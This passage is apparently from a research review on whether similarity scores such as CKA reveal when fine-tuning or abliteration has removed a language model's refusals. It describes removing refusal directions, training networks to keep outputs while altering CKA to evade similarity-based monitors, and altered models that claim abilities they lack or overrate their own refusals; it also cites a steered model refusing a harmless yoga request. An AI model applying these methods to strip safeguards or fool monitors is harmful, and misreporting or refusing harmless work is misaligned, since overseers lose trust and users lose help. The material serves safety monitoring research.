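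Many different hidden representations can serve the same function, because W₂ can undo any invertible map applied to W₁. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. Retraining only W₂ can also give the network an entirely new function without changing the hidden layer, so every similarity score for that layer stays at exactly one.

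Some solutions tie representation more closely to behavior. Among all the networks that solve a task, those with the smallest total squared weights have the same similarity table, which the training data determine. The same is true of those that minimize the combined size of the hidden activations and the second layer's weights. This second group also has the lowest average error when random noise perturbs the weights. In contrast, networks that are equally robust to noise in the inputs can have different tables. Training often favors small weights, which may be why separately trained networks so often have similar representations.

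For these smallest-weight networks, the function determines the representation, but a safety check requires inferring the function from the representation. The formulas for these networks show that this inference can still fail, because the similarity table depends on which input patterns the task distinguishes and how strongly, but not on which outputs it assigns to them. Suppose one output means "refuse" and its negative means "comply". If every label is reversed, the smallest-weight network for the new task has exactly the same similarity table but does the opposite on every input.

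The activations of networks with nonlinear operations can also change without changing the predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then altered its activations on 1,024 images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set, so a low similarity score between the two versions would have wrongly suggested a change in behavior.

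These constructions prove what is possible, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning does anything similar. A fine-tuned language model usually stays close to the original, so it is unlikely to arrive at an arbitrary rearrangement. It also has dozens of layers to compare. If training changes only how one layer processes its input, the score for that input is exactly one, but the layer's output will differ, and scores from that point on can fall. How much they fall again depends on how much variance the difference has and how many of the comparison inputs it affects.

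## Controlled experiments: altered representations with measured effects on function

To find out what a network loses when its activations change but a similarity score stays near one, several research groups have altered representations in known ways and measured both the score and some aspect of function, usually accuracy. A measure can fail such a test by staying high when the network has lost an ability, or by falling when the network works as well as before. Klabunde and colleagues found only a little work of this kind in their survey, but it includes clear examples of both failures.

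### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues evaluate similarity measures like statistical tests. A measure should be sensitive, giving a large distance when a change affects function, and specific, giving a small distance when it does not. Their threshold for a large distance is the distance between two BERT models pretrained the same way from different random starting weights. Because such models make very similar predictions on ordinary data, they count a change as detectable only if it produces a larger distance than this.

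The sensitivity test deleted principal components from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. Each round of deletions was followed by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews. With all 768 components, the probe was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change became detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
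|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

When a layer was reduced to about 23 of its 768 components, its CKA distance from the intact layer was still no greater than that of a second BERT. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

These percentages depend on a lenient baseline, because two separately pretrained models can differ much more than a fine-tuned model and its original. Someone checking a fine-tuned model could detect the deletions earlier with each measure by using a stricter baseline, such as the distance between the original and a version fine-tuned on harmless text.

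PWCCA has the opposite fault, because a random difference in starting weights can affect it more than a large difference in depth. Ding and colleagues compared the layers of five pairs of BERT models trained from different random starts. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers three apart in one model. For the same to hold under Procrustes distance, the gap within one model had to be four or five layers.

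### Ranking models by how differently they behave

Both tests rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also built benchmarks that measure function directly. In each benchmark, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and computed how far every other representation was from it and how much the two differed in accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy differences do. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

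| What varies | Function measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining start and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining start and layer | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining start and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
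| Pretraining start and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining start and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The fourth row comes closest to a test of fine-tuning. It uses 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different random seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on pairs that share their words but not their meaning ("the judge saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the judge"). All three measures detected part of this difference, even though they were computed on ordinary pairs. The scores can therefore reflect differences in a behavior that the comparison inputs don't test, and some of the sensitivity to random seeds that looked like a fault in PWCCA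 evidently reflects differences in function. CKA was the weakest of the three, and the gaps were statistically significant at most layers. Its correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank.

In the last two rows, where both the pretraining and the fine-tuning varied, none of the measures was very useful. Correlations were also low for 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures, at 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that two sources of variation are harder to account for than one. They offered the sets as a challenge for future measures.

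Later tests have not produced a settled ranking of the measures. Klabunde and colleagues describe one test in which Procrustes distance and CKA tracked function better than the CCA measures, and another in which a newer measure, GULP, outperformed both CKA and the CCA family. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) tested measures by disabling parts of a network, a method called ablation. They conclude that interpretability methods should build on measures tested this way. *ReSi* (2024) extends the approach to six tests across graphs, language and images.

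### Low scores for networks that still work

A low CKA can be as misleading as a high one. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, study what happens when some of the inputs move together through activation space while the rest stay put. They prove that as the distance moved grows without limit, linear CKA between the old and new activations approaches a fixed value, whatever the direction. Written in terms of the share f of inputs that move, it is

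CKA → f/(1 − f) × (||m||² / V) × √D,

where m is the original mean activation of the moved inputs (measured from the overall mean), V is the layer's total variance and D is the participation ratio.

If the toy layer's activation for the threatening letter moves far along a third dimension, f is 1/4, ||m||² and V are both 10, and √D is 1.10, so CKA falls toward 0.37. The model's output does not change if the next layer gives that third dimension no weight.

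The limit is even lower when a single outlier moves among many inputs. With 10,000 inputs, D = 10 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the mean, CKA approaches 0.0003 as the outlier moves farther away, although the other 9,999 activations are unchanged. However, the outlier has to move about 56 times the typical distance to bring CKA down to 0.7, according to the formula for moving a share of the inputs.

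An outlier common to both models has the reverse effect. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few dominant data points were responsible for the high CKA between the later layers of large image networks. If such points remain dominant after fine-tuning, they will dominate both models' similarity tables and keep the score high regardless of how the representations of other inputs change.

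Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on a trained image classifier, using its activations for 10,000 pictures at the last layer before the output. They fitted boundaries that separated the ten classes with about 91 percent accuracy, then moved all of one class's activations in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA soon dropped to nearly zero, but the same boundaries still classified the pictures as accurately as before. In an artificial data set of two separate clouds of points, moving one cloud brought linear CKA below 0.2. Versions of CKA with a distance-based kernel also fell, except for one that focused so narrowly on close neighbors that it is little use for comparing networks.

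They then trained networks to produce CKA values of their choosing. The training objective rewarded each network for keeping its original outputs and for matching a target map of the CKA between each pair of its layers. The original classifier had an accuracy of 85.9 percent. Accuracy was 85.5 percent after they raised the CKA between all layers and 85.4 percent after they lowered it. They also made the maps resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. In the last hidden layer of a network trained for high CKA, a group of pictures from a single class had moved far away from the rest. This is the mechanism described in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify it.

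These maps compare layers within one network, so they do not directly compare a fine-tuned model with its original. They do show that a network's outputs only loosely constrain its CKA values. Davari and colleagues also found a case of the more familiar error, high CKA between layers that differ. The early layers of a normally trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and of one trained on random labels, even though the filters in those layers looked nothing alike.

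### Stitched networks

Another way to test whether two representations are interchangeable is to swap them. In model stitching, a researcher takes one network's activations at some layer, passes them through a simple trained map and feeds the result into the next layer of a second network. If the combined network performs well, the second network can use the first one's representation.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. They began with the map that best aligned the two networks' activations, then trained it for accuracy. In one network they tracked during this training, performance improved while the CKA between the mapped activations and the second network's own activations fell.

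They also stitched a network to itself. The stitching map initially left the network unchanged, and training then penalized CKA while rewarding performance. CKA dropped below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. Stitched pairs of separately trained networks had average CKAs of 0.92 and 0.88 for the two designs they measured. A network can therefore score lower against a working version of itself than against a different network.

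The low CKA that Csiszárik and colleagues found may correctly reflect unusual activations, and it is an error only if read as evidence of lost ability. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that a map trained for accuracy tends to produce activations unlike any the receiving network normally processes, which happen to give the right answers. They tested whether each measure rated a layer as most similar to itself. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance always did, but stitched accuracy did so only 64 percent of the time in one type of image network and 24 percent in another. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports successfully stitching models trained for entirely different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers.

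Accuracy on a standard test set is also a narrow measure of function. The 100 BERT copies had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs but behaved very differently from one another on misleading ones. A stitched or manipulated classifier that keeps its accuracy may likewise behave differently on untested inputs.

### Erasing a concept

A more recent experiment more closely resembles removing a refusal direction. Concept erasure edits a representation so that a linear classifier can no longer predict some property from it. Pont and Garth (2026) compared many such methods in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* and computed the linear CKA between the original and edited representations.

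One of their data sets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the birds appear on the matching background. The methods erased information about the background, and Pont and Garth then trained a new linear classifier to identify the type of bird. The classifier's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. In another data set, Jigsaw, the methods erased information about whether an online comment mentions gender or sexual orientation, and the task was then to recognize toxic comments.

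| Data set and edit | Linear CKA with the unedited version | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no edit | 1 | 56.5% | 89.0% |
| Waterbirds, four methods (INLP, LEACE, RLACE, LEOPARD) | 0.854–0.862 | 13.7–27.9% | 85.2–85.7% |
| Jigsaw, no edit | 1 | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Jigsaw, the same four methods | about 0.99 | 52.6–55.6% | 65.8–67.6% |
| Jigsaw, Obliviator (a nonlinear method) | 0.17 | 52.6% | 64.4% |

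On Waterbirds, the worst-off group lost at least half of its accuracy, while overall accuracy fell by less than four points. The CKA values were not close to one, however. A score of 0.855 allows the similarity table to change by about 60 percent of its size, so a careful reader would have had some warning. But that reader could not have told from the score that nearly all the lost accuracy was on rare combinations of bird and background.

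On Jigsaw, worst-group accuracy was about as low before the edit as after it, so Pont and Garth's own figures don't support citing it as another case where high CKA went with degraded worst-group accuracy. The notable change was in how well a linear classifier could detect the erased property. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, its score fell from 42 to below 10, even though CKA was nearly perfect at about 0.99. More flexible classifiers could still recover much of the property, so the information was not entirely gone.

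The last row shows that methods with very different CKA scores can perform similarly. On Jigsaw, Obliviator and LEACE had CKA scores of 0.17 and about 0.99, but their worst-group accuracy was practically the same and their overall accuracy differed by about three points. Pont and Garth also used their own method to separate the concept from the task before erasing the concept, which often lowered CKA and improved worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy to between 66 and 75 percent for the four methods in the table.

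Since they trained new classifiers after each edit, a later layer with unchanged weights could do worse than these results.

### Why a feature in use can carry little variance

CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, which would be harmless if the features that matter most for a network's behavior also had the most variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether they do by training networks to compute several unrelated features, each with its own output, so that every feature had the same role.

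In their simplest experiment, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a small network that takes 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. One output had to copy a single input, which is easy. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, which is hard. The trained network did both perfectly on new data. But *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard one explained only about 5 percent.

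If one direction has at least half the variance, the participation ratio D is at most 4. The deletion formula then gives a CKA of at least √(1 − 0.05² × 4), or about 0.995, after deleting a direction with 5 percent of the variance.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network uses the weak direction. They took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, much as one estimates a refusal direction, and added multiples of it to the activations. This flipped the network's answers about that feature on every input, and only extremely large shifts changed its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one, so a modest change in the activations could reverse an answer. When they kept only the top two principal components, accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, where it did not improve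 until they kept at least four.

Comparisons between networks were misleading for the same reason. Under representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method related to CKA, a network computing both features looked very similar to one computing only the easy feature and very different from one computing only the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard task even looked less similar to each other than to networks doing easier tasks.

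Factors other than difficulty also reduced a feature's variance. Features that the network learned later had less variance, and teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easy one. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples had less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers trained on English-like sentences, features with two possible values tended to have less variance near the output than features with many.

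Refusal fits this description fairly well. A chat model learns it after pretraining, uses it for a small share of requests, and in the simplest case has only two outcomes to choose between. Low variance is therefore plausible, but this conclusion extrapolates from small networks. Whether a request is harmful may be an easy feature by the later layers, and it would have more variance if half the comparison inputs were harmful. The pattern also has exceptions. In one family of image networks, shape had more variance than color, although color was easier to learn, and dropout, a common training technique, slightly reversed the bias in some small networks. The variance of the refusal direction therefore has to be measured in each chat model.

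Switching to a measure that ignores variance would not necessarily help. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two dimensions of their small network's last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its two outputs, so a measure that counted every dimension equally would mostly compare noise. Cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance, gave similarly biased results. The researchers still see some value in such comparisons, since the network with both features resembled the easy-feature network because of a computation they shared. High similarity was evidence of that overlap, but it did not show that the two networks computed all the same things.

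### From altered networks to fine-tuned ones

These experiments show that function can be lost despite a high similarity score and preserved despite a low one. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't involve deleting a model's 745 smallest components or training it to draw a carrot in its CKA map. Davari and colleagues also say that some of their problem cases may not arise in many applications.

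The alterations also leave out much of what fine-tuning does. Deletion and concept erasure change one layer's activations, and the researchers compare only that layer. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so a change that the score misses at one layer may show up in the score at a later layer. Later layers can also adapt to an earlier change and cancel its effect on behavior.

Abliteration also removes a chosen direction, so the erasure results should apply to it better than to supervised or reward-based fine-tuning. However, abliteration edits many parts of a model at once, and its effects can build up from layer to layer.

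Some evidence comes from real training. The 100 BERT copies were ordinary fine-tuned models, and their similarity scores were moderately informative about a hidden difference in behavior. CKA did worse in a case that Csiszárik and colleagues mention from work by Mirzadeh and colleagues. As networks learned tasks one after another, CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

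The manipulation experiments apply most directly when someone has a reason to cheat. CKA is differentiable, so a developer can add it to a training objective. Davari and colleagues did this to change the score while preserving the outputs. They did not try to change the outputs while preserving the score against the original model, which is what someone hiding a change in behavior would want. Csiszárik and colleagues warn that analyses like theirs could help a malicious user evade detection based on representational similarity, and Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown.

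As a more realistic test than deleting components, Ding and colleagues suggested building models with a known hidden fault, such as a backdoor that makes them misclassify certain inputs, and checking whether an interpretability tool reveals it. A chat model with its refusals deliberately removed can serve the same purpose, since both the original model and the change in behavior are known.

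## Models whose refusals were removed

### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction at every layer made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

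The effect varied between models. With a permanent version of the edit, Llama-2 7B complied with 80 percent of a standard set of harmful requests without its default instructions, which include safety guidelines, but with only 23 percent when given them. Qwen 7B complied with 75 to 79 percent either way. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found the same mechanism in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected direction ended refusals and left the model's abilities intact, while removing other candidate directions damaged the model and left some refusals in place.

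Later work revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of activation space with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction), and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing activations along any of them had much the same effect, with fewer answers to harmful requests but more refusals of harmless ones.

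Recognizing harm and refusing to help may also be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different tokens of the prompt. When a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) suppressed a model's refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

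If refusal depends on five or fewer directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a model can lose it while nearly everything else in that layer stays the same. The deletion formula implies that CKA at that layer will stay near one if those directions carry little of the variance, but the research on refusal directions doesn't establish that they do.

### Three versions with similar harmful compliance

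Kabir and Tiganj measured how similarity scores change when refusals are removed in different ways. On their five-point scale, the original Qwen model averaged 1.04 and 1.60 on two sets of harmful requests. Its reward-trained, supervised and abliterated versions averaged between 4.59 and 4.98, and the three Llama versions scored between about 4.6 and 5. Kabir and Tiganj then gave each version and its original the same harmful prompts, pooled the activations over each prompt, and computed linear CKA and representational similarity analysis at every layer.

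In both model families and under both measures, the reward-trained version was closest to the original and the supervised version was furthest. Kabir and Tiganj plot the scores without listing them, so their results give the order of the versions but don't establish that any scored near 1.

Abliteration changed the models more than reward training did, which is surprising because abliteration removes one direction, while reward training can adjust every weight. This is probably because the effects of abliteration's many edits build up from layer to layer.

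Two features of the measurement may have raised the scores. The main comparison used only harmful prompts, so CKA would not detect any shift that was the same for all of them. Pooling also mixes all the other tokens with the last few tokens of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal directions.

In another comparison, the similarity scores matched behavior. Kabir and Tiganj used rewards to train further versions, each on just eight prompts from a single category, such as privacy or deception, and tested them on 16 categories. The resulting models complied with harmful requests well outside their training category. They behaved much alike, and their activations were also very similar.

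### Changes beyond refusal

The altered versions differed in many ways besides their similarity scores. The table gives their results on five tests, in percent. The first measures how often the model complied with harmful requests from two further sets. The second measures how often the model went along with a question about something that doesn't exist, usually by inventing details. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and BBQ tests whether it falls back on social stereotypes. Higher scores are better on these last three.

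| Version | Harmful compliance | Accepts nonexistent things | GSM8K | IFEval | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 23.3 | 16.0 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama, reward-trained | 80.7 | 97.0 | 77.5 | 60.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama, abliterated | 77.6 | 12.5 | 77.0 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama, supervised | 46.0 | 98.3 | 2.4 | 23.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen, original | 23.6 | 60.8 | 83.8 | 68.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen, reward-trained | 74.4 | 98.8 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 75.9 |
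| Qwen, abliterated | 68.7 | 75.5 | 84.7 | 69.5 | 79.8 |
| Qwen, supervised | 67.3 | 96.8 | 74.6 | 24.9 | 44.7 |

The first column qualifies the claim that the versions were equally harmful, because the supervised Llama model complied with these requests much less often than the other two altered versions. In both families, the version with the highest CKA similarity to the original complied most often and the version with the lowest complied least, so the scores would have misled anyone using them to decide which altered model had best kept its refusals.

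Reward training also led the models to claim they had done things they could not do, and the Llama version's acceptance of nonexistent things rose from 16 to 97 percent. A short round of further training that rewarded honest statements about what the model couldn't do lowered that rate to 2 percent, but lowered harmful compliance only to 76 percent. The versions most similar to their originals had therefore changed in at least two ways, and further training could largely reverse one without the other.

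### Did the scores track broad damage?

The supervised versions had the lowest similarity and the greatest loss of ability. Supervised training reduced the Llama model's GSM8K score from 76.9 to 2.4 percent, while reward training left it at 77.5 percent. This suggests that CKA responded to general damage rather than specifically to the loss of refusals. If so, a monitor that flags low CKA would detect the removal of refusals only when it also damaged the model's other abilities.

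The rest of the table only partly fits that reading. On Llama, abliteration did less collateral damage than reward training. It lowered the BBQ score by 2 points, compared with 15 for reward training, and didn't increase the acceptance of nonexistent things. If the similarity scores tracked damage alone, the abliterated Llama model should have been closest to the original, but the reward-trained one was. CKA seems to have measured how much the activations changed on these prompts, which overlaps only partly with damage.

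The size of the damage to Qwen is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reported that Qwen scored 9.1 percent on GSM8K after supervised training, while the revised version reports 74.6 percent. Both versions reported that the supervised Qwen model followed instructions poorly.

Differences in training could also explain the ordering. Supervised training used a learning rate 100 times higher than reward training and a different number of updates. Kabir and Tiganj explain that they also had to choose when to stop supervised training. Stopping early left compliance noticeably below that of the reward-trained models, while continuing degraded the models further. They acknowledge that the supervised models' greater drift may partly come from these settings rather than from learning by example. Training a version on harmless answers with the same settings would help separate the effects,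 but the comparison doesn't include one.

They also tested only two models and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the experiment can't show that reward training generally preserves representations better than supervised training. It does show that versions with near-maximum compliance on the same tests can differ greatly in CKA, whatever the cause of the difference.

### What remained of recognition and refusal

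To find out whether the altered models still recognized harmful requests, Kabir and Tiganj asked them to assess the requests instead of answering them. The models rated how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse, and whether a helpful answer would contain usable harmful guidance. The reward-trained models gave about the same ratings as the originals. Ratings collapsed in the supervised models, although part of the collapse may reflect a general inability to follow instructions. The abliterated Llama model's ratings stayed near the original's, while the abliterated Qwen model's ratings fell between those of the original and supervised models.

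An instruction to consider safety before answering reduced the reward-trained models' harmful compliance to near the original level, but had much less effect on the supervised models. So the retained knowledge could still influence behavior. But the models assessed their own behavior poorly. When asked how likely they were to refuse harmful requests, most of the altered Qwen versions rated themselves very likely to refuse.

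Kabir and Tiganj next estimated the refusal direction in the original model and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along it in each altered version. Abliteration removed nearly all of this separation. Reward training kept considerably more of it than supervised training did, which agrees with the CKA ordering for the two trained versions.

They then tried to repair the models. On each harmful prompt, they moved the altered model's activation along the refusal direction toward the original model's value on that prompt, leaving all other directions unchanged. As a control, they did the same with random directions. Restoring the refusal direction brought back many refusals in the abliterated models, some in the reward-trained ones, and almost none in the supervised ones.

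This suggests that reward training mainly changed how the model uses its refusal direction, much as new weights after an unchanged layer can change what a network does. CKA also did not predict which models would be easiest to repair. The reward-trained models were closer to the originals by CKA, but the abliterated models recovered better. The repair needs the original model's activations for every prompt, so it is more a diagnostic test than a practical remedy. Restoring one direction also can't show that everything else relevant to safety is intact.

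Other researchers found that a model can still recognize harmful prompts after harmless fine-tuning weakens its refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the tendency toward refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers after such training, but the tendency toward compliance grew earlier and became stronger. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate in the fine-tuned model's activations, and attributes the loss of safety to a greater inclination to comply. In *Q-realign* (2026), however, fine-tuning markedly reduced this separation as harmful answers became more common. Its experiments included training data with varying proportions of harmful examples, which may explain part of the difference.

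The refusal direction can also change a great deal when refusals disappear. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful prompts activated the original refusal directions less, the directions themselves drifted, and the model complied with more harmful requests. These changes progressed together, so their timing alone doesn't prove that the drift caused the compliance. The experiment does show that a measure aimed at refusal directions can detect a loss of refusals after very little training.

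But such a measure can also give a false alarm. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a series of harmless tasks and tried two ways of preserving safety. One mixed in examples of refusals and helpful answers, and the other trained the model to match the original's output probabilities. On Mistral, adding the examples cut the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 51 percentage points compared with the original model, while matching probabilities cut it by 5. Yet adding the examples rotated the refusal direction further from its original position than matching probabilities did. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that looked unsafe by 53 points.

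On Llama, the models trained on safety examples mostly kept refusing even after Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction they had estimated in those same models. They examined one fixed layer, so another direction elsewhere may have controlled refusal. Still, their results count against using the survival of the original direction as a proxy for safe behavior.

### Models whose CKA fell clearly

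The clearest layer-by-layer CKA measurements come from models that lost some of their refusals by accident. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, none of them harmful. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent for the smaller model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent for the larger one. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions changed by less than three points in either model.

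Zhu and colleagues computed CKA between each model and its original at the last token of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The layers in the table are numbered from zero.

| Model and layer | CKA on harmful prompts | CKA on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 10 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 |
| 7B, layer 10 | 0.913 | 0.934 |
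| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 |

CKA would have shown that these models had changed. But the drop at the last layer was about as large on harmless prompts as on harmful ones in the smaller model, and larger on harmless prompts in the larger model. Most of the drop probably reflects the long chains of reasoning that the models now write out. They still refused most harmful requests and could still answer science questions, so CKA can fall sharply without general damage or a wholesale loss of refusals.

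Zhu and colleagues learned more from the scores by comparing the two sets of prompts. At each layer, they divided the loss of CKA on harmful prompts by the loss on harmless ones. This ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the smaller model and at 1.50 in layer 17 of the larger one. A ratio above one doesn't necessarily mean that training affected safety in particular, because harmful prompts, like pictures of a single class, may differ only subtly from one another.

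The researchers tested whether these peaks were useful by repeating the training with a penalty for moving activations along a direction that separates refusal from compliance. In the larger model, applying the penalty to layers 15 to 19, around the peak, reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled to 11.3 percent. In the smaller model, applying it around the peak left the share at 18.7 percent, and the share returned to 10.0 percent only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32. CKA thus helped locate where to intervene but missed some of the relevant layers in the smaller model.

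A linear classifier using either model's activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98 percent accuracy, both before and after fine-tuning. A second classifier, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did better than always guessing the more common outcome before fine-tuning but not after. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but have stopped acting on it. The refusal result is weaker evidence because the smaller model fulfilled only about 26 of the 300 requests before fine-tuning, so the classifier had few examples of compliance to learn from.

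In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues make the strongest case for using CKA to monitor safety. They fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, on 2,000 harmless examples and compared each model's last layer before and after. In the table, "protected" means they also penalized changes to directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts.

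| Guard model | Refusals, original | Refusals and CKA, fine-tuned | Refusals and CKA, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0%, CKA 0.00 | 75%, CKA 0.98 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5%, CKA 0.83 | 20%, CKA 0.86 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15%, CKA 0.83 | 25%, CKA 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA predicts safety behavior better than the distance the activations have moved. Their Granite Guardian results fit this conclusion, since CKA collapsed along with refusals and recovered with them. But the fine-tuned model no longer produced coherent output, and several other measures of its activations also fell to exactly zero, including the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The model looks more like it was broken than like it lost only its refusals, and an ordinary test of its answers would have revealed the problem.

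The other two models both had a CKA of 0.83, but refusals fell in one and rose in the other. These refusal rates are rough because they come from a keyword search of the answers to 20 prompts, so a change from 5 to 15 percent means three refusals instead of one. WildGuard also has a larger test, in which harmful requests succeeded 9.2 percent of the time with the original model, 17.1 percent after fine-tuning and 3.6 percent with the protected version. CKA differed by only 0.03 between the fine-tuned and protected versions.

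The guard model results also give a rough idea of how much of the variance the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can account for. Hossain and colleagues report the ratio of the distance between the two groups' averages to the sum of the groups' typical spreads. If the groups are equal in size and spread, a ratio of F means the contrast accounts for about F²/(1 + F²) of the variance. The original guard models had ratios of 0.62 to 0.97, or 28 to 48 percent of the variance. Chat models may differ, and the harmless prompts here were simple factual questions that had little in common with the harmful ones. But where the contrast is this large, CKA on a mixed set of prompts will depend heavily on whether the model still separates the two groups, and a model can separate them while complying with both.

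## Models that gained or lost a narrow skill

Developers usually fine-tune a model to teach it something, such as programming or another language, and sometimes to make it forget something. Either change can be obvious to users, but similarity scores often reflect it only weakly. One application of CKA depends on this low sensitivity.

### Recognizing a model's descendants

A company that releases a model's weights may suspect that another developer's supposedly new model is a fine-tuned copy. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking this by computing linear CKA between the two models. For the check to work, the score should stay high however much the copier has trained the model, and it should be low for models with separate origins.

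They tested the idea on Llama-2-7B and models others had built from it. They compared the models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column below gives the relative change in the similarity table that each layer 18 score allows.

| Model | Subject of further training | Amount of training text (tokens) | Linear CKA | Change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
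| Llama-2-finance-7B | Finance | 5 million | 0.9950 | 10% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | Conversation | 370 million | 0.9985 | 5% |
| WizardMath-7B | Math problems | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 6% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Chinese | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 7% |
| Code Llama 7B | Programming | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 10% |
| Llemma-7B | Mathematics | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 9% |
| Unrelated models, average | – | – | 0.22 | – |

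CKA distinguishes descendants from unrelated models very well, because the gap between their scores is very large. But the scores hardly reflect how much training a descendant has had. Llemma's further training used 140,000 times as much text as the finance model's, yet Llemma scored slightly higher. In a direct comparison of the weights, the finance model scored 0.998 and Llemma scored 0.010.

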